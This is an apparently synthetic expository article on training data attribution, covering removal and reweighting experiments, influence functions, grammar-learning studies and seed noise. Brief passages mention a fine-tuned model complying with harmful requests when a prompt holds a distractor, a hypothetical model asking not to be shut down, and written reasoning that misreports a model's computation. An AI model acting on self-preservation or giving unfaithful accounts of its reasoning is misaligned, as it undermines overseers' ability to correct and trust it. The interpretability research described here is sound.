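# Tracing a Model's Reasoning by Changing Its Training Data

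## The idea of questioning a model through its training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to determine how much each training example contributed to a machine learning model's behaviour. The most direct method is to change the training set slightly, retrain the model, and check which behaviours have changed. If a chatbot stops giving a certain kind of bad advice when it is retrained without a certain kind of web page, those pages probably contributed to the advice. Engineers use such experiments, and estimates of their results that take less computation, to find mislabelled data and to decide what to train on next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, since the examples that most shaped a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

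### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is also numbers, such as the pixel values of a photo or codes for the words in a sentence. Layers of arithmetic combine the input with the weights to produce a prediction. Large language models have billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

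Training improves them by way of examples. Each example pairs an input with a training target, the output that the example teaches the model to produce, which can be anything from a one-word label to a long written answer. A loss function turns the gap between prediction and target into a number. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target, so that a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 costs only 0.01. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight at once: it shows which way, and how steeply, the loss would move if each weight rose slightly. The training program then takes a small step downhill,

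$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $z$ for the example, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. It does the same with the next example (in practice, with a batch of them), over and over. With a loss like this one, examples that the model already gets right have small gradients and hardly move the weights. Examples it gets badly wrong move them much more.

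Language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of that year's international report, notes that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the main training. Fine-tuning also takes much less computation to repeat than pretraining, which makes it convenient for experiments.

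Training does not produce a statement of the rule the model follows. It selects weights for low loss on the examples, whatever rule achieves it. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining neural networks with reasons*, describe the numbers training produces as difficult to interpret in human terms. Observing the model's outputs does not reveal the rule either. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) points out that any particular output could come from many different processes, from plain memorisation to creative problem solving.

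### Changing the data and training again

The proposal is to experiment on the training set. The researcher first picks a behaviour measure, a number that tracks the behaviour, such as accuracy, the probability of a given answer or the rate of refusals. The researcher then makes a data change, an alteration of the training set that targets something the model might be relying on. The last step is counterfactual retraining, which means training again on the changed data, with all else held fixed, to see how the model would have turned out. If the behaviour measure moves by more than chance would explain, the altered examples contributed to the behaviour, and whatever they have in common is a candidate for what the model relied on. This last inference needs the most care, because any group of examples has many things in common.

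Most methods of explanation hold the trained model fixed and vary its inputs. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* describes the alternative, which is to treat the model as a function of its training data. In its example, a model learned from 222 penguins to predict a penguin's sex from body measurements. The author trained it once on all the birds and then 222 more times, leaving out a different bird each time. The change caused by dropping one example is called its leave-one-out effect. Removing the most influential bird shifted the predicted probability of "female" by about 1.2 percentage points on average. Because a list of influential birds explains little by itself, the author also looked for what they had in common and found that they tended to have deep bills.

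This procedure is impractical for a large model. By the same chapter's estimate, leaving out each of 1,000 examples in turn would take almost three years for a model that takes a day to train. Researchers therefore estimate the effects without retraining, retrain only for a few well-chosen changes, or use only fine-tuning. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) takes the last approach, fine-tuning a model and directly observing how a single item changes its outputs.

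Training data can be changed in four ways. Training roughly minimises a sum $\sum_i m_i L(z_i,\theta)$ over all the examples, where the multiplier $m_i$ is normally the same for each example.

- Removing an example sets its multiplier to zero. This tests whether a behaviour needs the example.
- Adding an example puts a new term into the sum, and can show whether a behaviour gives way when the data contain a case against it.
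- Reweighting keeps every example but raises or lowers some multipliers, so that those examples count for more or less.
- Rewriting replaces $z_i$ with an edited version: the same photo under another label, or the same question with one phrase cut from the answer.

Removal is the extreme case of reweighting, and the two can give different results. In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) plotted two data points whose complete removal shifts a regression by the same amount, but at intermediate weights the regression was clearly more sensitive to one of them. Rewriting is more precise than removal because it can change one property of an example and leave the rest in place, whereas removal takes out everything the model learned from the example.

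*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, applies the whole procedure to a current kind of problem. After a late stage of fine-tuning, the open language model OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests far more often, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor. Goodfire compared the model's internal activity during the bad behaviour with its activity on individual training examples to find the examples likely to have caused the behaviour. It then edited the dataset and retrained the model to check whether those examples were the cause.

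"Training again" can mean starting from fresh random weights (a cold start) or continuing from the finished model's weights (a warm start). Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*, a teaching page, notes that the two give the same result when the loss has a single smooth valley, but that this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. A warm start takes less compute, but it keeps much of what the first model learned from the removed examples.

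### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a classifier has to sort pictures into class A and class B. Every A in its training set is a red square and every B is a blue circle. The classifier can tell them apart by colour alone or by shape alone, and it will score perfectly on new red squares and blue circles whichever it uses.

A version with two weights can be worked out by hand. The score is $w_c c + w_s s$, and a positive score means A. Red counts as $c=+2$ and blue as $c=-2$, while a square counts as $s=+1$ and a circle as $s=-1$, so colour is the stronger signal. Both weights start at zero. Every training example changes $w_c$ twice as much as $w_s$, so they end up at $w_c=2k$ and $w_s=k$ for some positive $k$. A red square scores $4k+k=5k$, which puts it in A. A blue square, which the training set never contained, scores $-4k+k=-3k$, which puts it in B. The classifier has learned mainly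 colour, though no training example gave evidence that colour matters more than shape.

Suppose we add a few blue squares labelled A to the training data and train again. The colour-heavy weights get these examples badly wrong, so the examples produce large gradients that push the colour weight down and the shape weight up. With enough training, the colour weight becomes negligible beside the shape weight. The share of held-out blue squares that the classifier labels A, which is our measure of behaviour, rises from zero to 100%. If shape had been the stronger signal originally (with the 2s and the 1s swapped), blue squares would have scored $+3k$ from the start, and the share would have been 100% before and after. A large shift therefore means that the original classifier preferred colour, and no shift means that it preferred shape. It "preferred" a feature only in the sense that the feature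 decided the answer when the two conflicted.

In a case this simple, showing the original classifier a blue square would reveal the preference without any retraining. Retraining adds evidence about where the preference came from, because the original data contained no conflicting cases and adding a few is enough to reverse it. The right answer depends on the label the experimenter chose, since marking the blue squares B would have made colour correct.

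A drawback of this experiment is that it replaces the model that prompted the question. In both versions of the story, the retrained classifier ends up relying on shape, so studying it alone would reveal nothing about the original; the evidence comes from comparing the two. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. Asking what would change, on average over several runs, if the model were retrained on different data is legitimate, but it is different from asking what produced an answer inside one particular trained model.

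Real networks behave much like the toy. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures of objects with controlled shape, texture and colour. They trained image networks on sets where two of these features predicted the label equally well, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour could be read more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. The less readable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to read from the trained network than from an untrained one. This test measures what a network represents, which is close but not identical to what it uses. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) measured a network's answers instead. After training on images with both a symbol and a background pattern, a small network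 scored 96% on the pattern alone and 33% on the symbol alone. The same kind of network scored 100% on symbols when trained on them alone, so it could learn the symbol but largely failed to when the pattern was also present.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that networks preferred features with stronger signals, such as those that take up more pixels, and had no inherent preference for colour. When the experimenters swapped the large and small features, the preferences reversed. When they made signal strength equal, no preference for colour, shape or texture remained. The result in the two-weight classifier was likewise due to the 2.

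The examples that show which feature a model relies on are those where the features disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, searches the existing training data for texts that contain a surface cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, it is probably relying on the cue. If the data contain no such examples, researchers have to create them or build whole training sets around them. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (Penzel, 2026) compares three networks that tell cats from dogs, one trained on unbiased data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. It compares them while gradually changing the colour of the fur in a picture.

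The same problem arises in language models when two habits always occur together in their training targets. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the experimenters rewrote the training prompts to ask for Spanish, the models afterwards wrote English in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals, the models wrote Spanish in ordinary letters. No training answer looked like either. The experimenters suspect that models learn only what is surprising to them. That would fit how gradient training works, since an example the model already predicts well changes it little.

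### What counts as reasoning

In these experiments, a piece of reasoning is any regularity or procedure on which an answer depends, such as "sort by colour". It need not be conscious, sensible or written down. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but that text is itself an output, and the answer may have depended on something else. *Vision* (2026), a paper on making AI agents easier to interpret, cites several studies in which written reasoning was not a faithful account of the underlying computation. It proposes changing the factors mentioned in an explanation and checking whether the decision changes too.

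For a language model, the competing rules are harder to state than colour and shape. The explainer *Influence functions* describes a model that produces a request not to be shut down. The model may have generalised that staying switched on is a good strategy for pursuing some goal, or stories in which an AI pleads for its life may simply be common in its training text. Both would produce the same request, but they would call for quite different responses from the developer.

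### From regression to language models

In the 1970s, statisticians were studying how a single data point affects a result. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) reexamined a classic dataset of ten differences in extra sleep between two sleeping drugs. Removing the largest value, 4.6 hours, lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24 but leaves the median at 1.3. To describe such sensitivity in general, he used the influence curve, which he had introduced in 1968. It shows roughly how much one additional observation would change an estimate, depending on that observation's value. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) developed it as a kind of derivative.

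A separate line of work studied deletion. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed refitting a regression with one data point left out and measuring how far the estimate moves. In a set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. The year that fitted worst, 1956, had little influence by comparison, which shows that a data point can fit poorly without being influential. Cook also showed that the extra regressions are unnecessary, because a little algebra gives the exact effect of each deletion from the single full fit.

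Neural networks have no such exact shortcut. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) took up the statisticians' question for modern machine learning. Earlier work had explained predictions in terms of a fixed model, and they wanted to explain where the model itself came from. They asked what would happen if a given training point were absent or had slightly different values. Retraining for every point was far too slow, so they estimated the answer from the effect of giving a point slightly more weight in training. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) date the revival of influence functions in deep learning to Koh and Liang's paper.

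*Tracing model outputs to the training data* (Anthropic, 2023), which accompanied the work of Grosse and colleagues, made the case for applying this idea to large language models. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of individual units and small circuits inside a network, works from the bottom up. Anthropic saw value in also working from the top down, from observable behaviour to the neurons and circuits responsible. This approach is attractive because some behaviours of interest, such as reasoning and role-playing, appear only in large models, where reverse engineering every circuit would be a huge task. Influential training text can then help distinguish between hypotheses about how a model produces its answers. If a model splices its answers together from its training data, the most influential passages should contain nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If they share only an abstract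 theme with it, the model has probably acquired a more general concept.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged a gap between this argument and their tools. They estimated influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters (weights) without retraining any of them, and warned that such estimates poorly match the results of actual retraining in neural networks. They also covered only pretraining, while much of an assistant's character comes from fine-tuning.

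Anthropic expected the two approaches to converge eventually, and some recent work tries to combine them. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) describe a model's behaviour with a simple regression on interpretable internal features, then calculate how each fine-tuning example shifts that regression. They also applied the older test of removing examples and retraining. Leaving out examples identified by the analysis raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the full set.

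## Removing one kind of example and training again

Linguists have run some of the most careful experiments with counterfactual retraining. Grammar suits the method because its rules are definite, small models can learn many of them, and a parser (a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences) can find most sentences of a given kind. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the pattern in "a beautiful five days". The pattern is rare, and it is odd English because "a" does not normally go with a plural noun. Language models still give such phrases a higher probability than scrambled versions of them, and Misra and Mahowald wanted to know what in the training data causes this.

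### One experiment, step by step

This kind of experiment starts with competing hypotheses that could each explain a model's answers. A model might accept "a beautiful five days" because it has stored examples of the pattern, or because it has generalised from more common, related phrases such as "a few days".

The next step is to find a change to the training data for which the hypotheses predict different results. Removing every example of the pattern should reduce the model's accuracy to chance if it needs those examples, but the model should keep much of its accuracy if it generalises from related patterns.

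Building the altered dataset is laborious. Misra and Mahowald used BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person encounters while growing up. Their first search pattern caught only 29 of the 49 examples they had identified by hand. The final version caught 17 of 18 in a fresh sample and found 2,448 examples in the collection, about 0.02% of the utterances. They removed these and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. A few examples had probably slipped through, so they also tested whether a few could matter by adding 300 examples of a scrambled pattern to the data. The results hardly changed.

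They then trained new models from random weights, three for each version of the data, and tested them on 2,027 phrases that did not occur in the training text. Each phrase came with four corrupted versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and one each with the article, adjective or number missing. A model was correct only if it scored the original phrase above all four, so guessing would yield $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%. The models trained on everything scored about 70%, compared with 47% for those trained without the pattern. The examples helped, but the models learned much of the pattern without them.

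To find out which related phrases the models had learned the target phrases from, Misra and Mahowald removed several candidates in turn, in addition to what they had already removed. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference. Removing phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go", made the target phrases much less probable. So did removing 571,874 cases of "a" before an adjective, which made adjectives and numbers equally common after "a".

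Removing that much text could itself damage the model, so the experiment needs a random-removal control, a comparison run in which the experimenters remove the same amount of text at random. Misra and Mahowald's control kept all the candidate phrases, and its models scored the target phrases higher than the models trained without the most important candidates did. The loss of text therefore could not explain the result. They also ran the tests on a crude model that only counts sequences of up to four words. The change in what follows "a" affected its results, but the other removals hardly did. The effect of that change may therefore reflect shallow word statistics, while the effect of "a few days" probably reflects something more abstract.

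In the cleanest designs, the hypotheses predict changes in opposite directions. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) examines how a learner comes to avoid "Tom laughed me". Under one account, preemption, hearing "Tom made me laugh" where "Tom laughed me" would have served is special evidence against the second form. Under the other, entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh" is evidence against that form, including "he laughed". Wang and colleagues trained models on transcripts of conversations with children. For each verb, they removed either the "made me laugh" sentences or an equal number of other sentences containing the verb. If preemption were right, "Tom laughed me" should be more probable after the first removal than after the second. For individual verbs, it was less probable. The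 models seem to have treated "made me laugh" as evidence for "Tom laughed me".

Wang and colleagues scored the probability of the ungrammatical sentence "Tom laughed me" by itself, rather than the gap between it and the probability of "Tom made me laugh". Removing sentences like "Tom made me laugh" from the training data makes them less probable, so the gap would shrink even if the probability of "Tom laughed me" stayed the same. They warn that using the gap can create an illusion of preemption.

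### How many runs it takes

Two models trained on identical data still differ, because each run starts from different random weights and usually processes the data in a different order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the results vary. The effect of a data change on the measured behaviour is detectable only if it is larger than this variation, called seed noise.

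Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If an experimenter trains one model on the full data and one on the altered data, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points. A gap of 5 points or more would occur about a quarter of the time even if the data change had no effect.

The remedy is to average over more runs. A common standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power: the experiment should report an effect that isn't there only one time in twenty, and should detect a real one four times out of five. The number of runs needed in each arm (one arm with the full data, one with the altered data) is then roughly

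$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the size of the effect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With $\sigma=3$, the formula reduces to about $141/\delta^2$. The last column below assumes 21 hours per run on a single graphics processor, which is what each of Misra and Mahowald's models took.

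| True effect | Runs per arm | Computing time for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 10.5 days |
| 3 points | 16 | 28 days |
| 2 points | 35 | 61 days |
| 1 point | 141 | 247 days |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed at the top of the table, because the standard deviation is uncertain with so few runs. There, 7 runs would be safer than 6.

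A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic for fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points on its three noisiest tasks. Scores on grammar tests can vary less. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation was 0.4 points on one test of determiner-noun agreement, but 2.5 points on a test where a relative clause separates a verb from its subject.

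Larger models have this problem too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters whose benchmark scores varied greatly between seeds, even when the models read the data in the same order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a training change on models with 3 billion parameters. Its effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 depending on the seed, while the scores of the unaltered models alone spanned 1.6 points. Occasionally, a run also goes badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs across five model sizes and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outlier seeds. An experimenter whose only altered run used an outlier seed could easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of the alteration.

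The error bars that usually accompany a benchmark score reflect the choice of test questions and leave out variation between training runs. For a test of 1,000 questions, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the usual error bar was 3.4 points either way and the variation from training was about twice as large.

A few training runs are enough to detect a large effect. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), another study of preemption, fine-tuning GPT-2 on data that amplified the relevant evidence raised a preference score by 0.73. Data that weakened the evidence lowered the score by 0.43, and control data raised it by 0.03. The standard deviations over five seeds were 0.07 or less, so there is little doubt that the data changed the score.

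Experimenters can also reduce the noise by pairing runs. Dai and colleagues started each altered model from the same initial weights as an unaltered one and gave it the remaining data in the same order. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is $(1-\rho)$ times the number in the table. A correlation of 0.8 would cut 141 to about 28. The correlation depends on the training setup, and the experimenter has to measure it.

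### What models learn from the sentences that remain

One rare phrase might be a special case. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 15 filters, each of which removes one kind of sentence from a collection of English Wikipedia text. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. They then tested whether a model trained on the remaining text still gave "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" a higher probability than "A sketch of lights don't appear". To do so, the model has to match the verb with "sketch" rather than the nearer noun "lights", in a construction absent from its training data.

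Patil and colleagues trained 160 models, using five seeds for each of two kinds of network on each of the 15 filtered collections and the full one. The networks were the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a running memory. Because the filters removed between 0.01% and 18.5% of the sentences, the researchers randomly cut every collection, including the full one, to 2.4 million sentences. The trimmed full collection served as a control for removing sentences at random.

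On the tests that matched the removed sentences, accuracy fell by an average of only 4.6 points for Transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. A few drops were much larger. Removing sentences whose subjects contain prepositional phrases lowered accuracy by 23 points for LSTMs and 8 for Transformers. Removing sentences in which "ever" follows "only" lowered it by 29 points for Transformers and 7 for LSTMs.

The small average changes in accuracy somewhat understate what the filters did. Accuracy depends only on which sentence of a pair is more probable. When Patil and colleagues compared the probabilities, they found that filtering tended to narrow the gap between the two sentences without reversing it. A model that started with a wide gap could lose much of it and still answer correctly. A researcher who wants to detect weakened rules as well as broken ones should therefore measure the gap.

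Dai and colleagues used the same 15 cases to look for what the filtered models had learned the rules from. They ranked the training sentences by influence score, an estimate of how much a behaviour measure changes when one example gets slightly more weight, and set aside everything that Patil's filters would have caught. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and trained again. Their control removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the high-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did in every case and for all five initialisations. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. The validation took 270 models and about 5,700 hours of processor time.

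These sentences helped mainly with the rule they were chosen for. Removing the set chosen for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, and on other rules by a median of 0.3. Many of the sentences shared part of the structure being tested. For example, one sentence chosen for a test of "themselves" in a sentence with a relative clause was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but no relative clause.

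The largest losses deserve some caution because they were mostly on rules the models had barely learned. On one of these rules, the original models scored 31%, while guessing would give 50%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the removal may only have changed how the models responded to the benchmark's sentence templates.

### Verbs that resist the passive

In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2026) altered and added sentences, as well as removing them, to test hypotheses about verbs like "last". English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting", though nobody teaches them this. One hypothesis is that learners notice that "last" is common in the active voice and almost absent from the passive. The other is that the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes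 some change, and a meeting doesn't change the hour it lasts. Verbs that don't change their object are also rare in the passive, so ordinary text cannot separate the two hypotheses.

Leong and Linzen trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million words of web text, with five seeds for each version. They measured the drop in log-probability from an active sentence to its passive version, so a larger drop means stronger resistance to the passive. Across verbs, the models' drops correlated closely with the drops in human ratings ($r \approx 0.9$).

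To test frequency, they took verbs that go easily into the passive and removed passive sentences until each verb's ratio of active to passive uses matched that of a resistant verb. "Drop" originally occurred 3,279 times in the active and 1,146 times in the passive. They cut the passives to 18 to match the ratio for "last", about 181 to 1. The drop in log-probability grew by 2 to 4 points in all twelve pairings of an easy verb with a resistant one, while unaltered verbs did not change significantly. In most pairings, though, the altered verb remained clearly less resistant than the verb it now matched in frequency, so frequency caused only part of the resistance.

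To test whether meaning matters, the researchers put verbs that resist the passive into the contexts of verbs that allow it easily. In one altered sentence, a pilot worried about a loose bomb "lasted it into the water outside of Savannah". They removed as many of each verb's original active sentences as they added, to keep the frequencies the same. When they replaced 70% of the active sentences that had an object, resistance to the passive fell by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 0.2 for unaltered verbs. The change consistently reduced resistance for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last", probably because most uses of "last" have no object ("expect it to last"), so the experiment altered only 9% of its occurrences.

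For the final experiment, Leong and Linzen invented a verb and inserted it into up to 2,000 active sentences, which either did or did not describe something happening to the object. The more of these sentences a model was trained on, the more it resisted using the verb in the passive, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis about meaning predicts less resistance when the verb appears in sentences where the object is strongly affected, but the models showed slightly more ($p = 0.049$). Leong and Linzen's discussion counts this result as support for the role of meaning. It is better read as weak evidence against that role, or as no evidence, because they tested the two groups of models on different sets of sentences. The evidence for the role of meaning therefore comes from the experiment with swapped verbs.

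### Adding what was missing

When a model fails at something, there may be no relevant training examples to remove. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, asked whether small models fail certain grammar tests because the network cannot learn the rule or because the training text contains too few examples of it. They took the nine tests on which GPT-2 Small did worst after training on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. For each test, they replaced 1% of the text with passages written by another language model, which contained about 3,000 sentences of the relevant kind. As a control, they trained a model on text that included 1% synthetic text not targeting any rule.

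Accuracy improved on eight of the nine tests. The largest gain was on a test of "only" and "ever", where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.4%, while the control scored 17.0%. On another test, about 30 examples raised accuracy from 37% to 72%. These gains rule out the idea that the network cannot pass these tests. It is less clear whether it learned the full rule, because the added sentences followed templates close to those in the benchmark. The "only" template always put "only" at the start of the sentence and "ever" later, so a model that learned just that association would do well.

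Renduchintala and Bhatia do not report repeated seeds, but their full results give some idea of how much the scores vary. On the "only" test, the models that received no examples aimed at it scored between 17.0% and 45.4%. Some of this range is probably noise, and some may be real transfer from related constructions. The model that did receive targeted examples scored 69.4%, well above this range. A smaller gain on another test, from 40.4% to 52.2%, is much less convincing, because a model trained with examples for a different rule reached 49.5%.

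### What the method offers and what it requires

The main advantage of these experiments over looking for patterns in existing data is that they change the training data. Among the verbs Leong and Linzen studied, frequency in the active correlated moderately with people's dislike of the passive ($r = 0.62$). That correlation could have come entirely from the verbs' meanings. Changing the frequency of "drop" while leaving its meaning alone showed that frequency had an effect of its own.

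The inference holds only if the experimenter changes the intended feature and nothing else important, which is hard to do. When a filter removes one kind of sentence, every other kind makes up a larger share of what remains. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) discusses a filter for complex questions that may have made the remaining text simpler, and so the rule easier to learn, while removing the most direct evidence for the rule. Removing sentences at random does not control for this, because it leaves the mix of sentences unchanged. A better control would remove sentences of similar complexity that are unrelated to the rule.

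Retraining also needs no theory of what goes on inside the network. Patil and colleagues could apply the same 15 filters to Transformers and LSTMs, although the two process sentences quite differently. Retraining does need a way to pick out the relevant examples. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained on filtered collections of up to 5.6 billion tokens. They require that particular examples carry the property being studied and that a filter can separate those examples from the rest. Many grammatical constructions roughly meet these requirements, but broad habits of chat assistants often do not, and filtering has failed to remove some of those habits.

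Finally, retraining can tell apart hypotheses that explain the same outputs, as it did for the two explanations of "a beautiful five days". However, it can only test hypotheses that someone has thought of, because the removed sentences may share some other feature that is responsible for the effect.

### Where a behaviour comes from and how it works

The main objection to this method is that retraining replaces the original model with a different one, as it did in the example of the red squares and blue circles. The results show which data a behaviour came from, but they give only indirect evidence about the steps the original model takes to reach its answer.

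Misra and Mahowald's results show this gap. Removing "a few days" and similar phrases did the most damage in models that had never seen the target pattern. The same removals made much less difference in models trained on its 2,448 examples, as the original was. The clearest evidence of generalisation from similar phrases therefore comes from models that had no direct examples, and the original may have relied more on such examples.

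The same problem affects null results. If a network can learn a rule from either of two sources, a model retrained without one of them may behave just as before, even if the original used that source. Removing both sources would reveal the dependence, provided the experimenter knows what both are.

Two models that learn a skill from the same examples may still use different mechanisms. In Patil's experiments, removing the same sentences from the training data lowered the accuracy of Transformers and LSTMs by about the same amount on average, even though an LSTM passes information along word by word and a Transformer can connect distant words directly. The average drop in accuracy therefore can't be used to identify which kind of network was trained.

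Training data still limits what the computation can be. A model that has never seen a construction cannot retrieve stored examples of it, so Misra and Mahowald's filtered models must have relied largely on some form of generalisation to score 47%. The original network had the same architecture and nearly the same data, so it could probably generalise in the same way. Showing that it does requires an experiment on the original network.

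*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) presents one such experiment. It edits the numbers that represent a word in its context inside a trained model, so that a grammatical feature takes a different value, and doesn't change the training data. If the model's predictions for the next words then change as the grammar requires, the model uses that feature. This tests what the model computes more directly than retraining does, but the researcher must find where the network represents the feature, and later layers may transform the edited numbers in ways that are hard to follow. It also doesn't show which training sentences led the model to learn the feature.

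## Estimating the effect of a data change without retraining

Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find the most influential of the 2.4 million sentences in their corpus. This method uses the finished model to estimate how much the weights would change if one example counted slightly more in training, and then how much the behaviour would change as a result. Removing each sentence in turn and retraining would have taken about 23 hours per run, or more than 6,000 years of processor time in total.

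### Giving one example slightly more weight

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L(z_i,\theta).$$

At a minimum the slope is zero, so $\nabla J(\hat\theta)=0$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The minimum moves by a small amount $\Delta$, to the point where the new slope is zero:

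$$\nabla J(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0.$$

Over short distances, the slope of $J$ changes in proportion to the distance moved. The Hessian, $H$, gives the proportion. It is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, and it records how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The first term is therefore about $H\Delta$. The second is about $\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, since $\epsilon$ is already small and the move changes the gradient only slightly. Solving for the move gives

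$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last step projects this move onto the behaviour measure, $b(\theta)$. A small move changes $b$ by the gradient of $b$ times the move. Dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves the influence score:

$$I(z,b)=-\nabla b(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example as $b$, but any measure with a gradient works. Accuracy is unsuitable because it jumps when an answer flips and is flat everywhere else. Dai and colleagues used a smooth function of the difference in log-probability between a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart.

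Removing an example takes away its weight of $1/n$, so the predicted change in behaviour is $-I/n$. Rewriting an example moves that weight from the old version to the new one, so the predicted change is the new version's score minus the old version's, divided by $n$.

The Hessian matters because moving the parameters in some directions raises the loss on the rest of the data more than moving them in others. If an example's gradient is equally large in two directions, but the loss has curvature 10 in one and 0.1 in the other, giving the example more weight moves the parameters a hundred times further in the flatter direction. Koh and Liang tested the Hessian's effect in a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without it, every 7 in the training set appeared helpful for classifying a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and any two images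 overlap to some degree. When they included the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

### An example with four numbers

A minimal example is a model with one weight, $\theta$, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, the best fit is the mean, 4. We can use $\theta$ itself as the behaviour measure.

Each number's loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H=1$. The gradient of the loss on 10 is $\theta-10=-6$. The number 10 therefore has an influence score of $-(1)(1)(-6)=6$, and removing it should change the fit by $-6/4=-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. Refitting on 1, 2 and 3 gives their mean, which is 2.

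The exact fit for any extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10 shows where the missing half comes from:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\frac{4+10\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}=4+\frac{6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

The influence function keeps the $6\epsilon$ and drops the division by $1+\epsilon$. This makes it a first-order estimate, which follows the tangent to the curve at $\epsilon=0$. For a small change such as $\epsilon=-0.01$, it gives 3.94, and the exact answer is 3.9394. At full removal, $\epsilon=-0.25$, the tangent is far from the curve. This is because the 10 supplied a quarter of the curvature that held the fit in place. Removing it lets the fit move more easily, but the estimate still uses the old curvature. Cook's exact formula for regression, from the 1970s, includes the missing correction.

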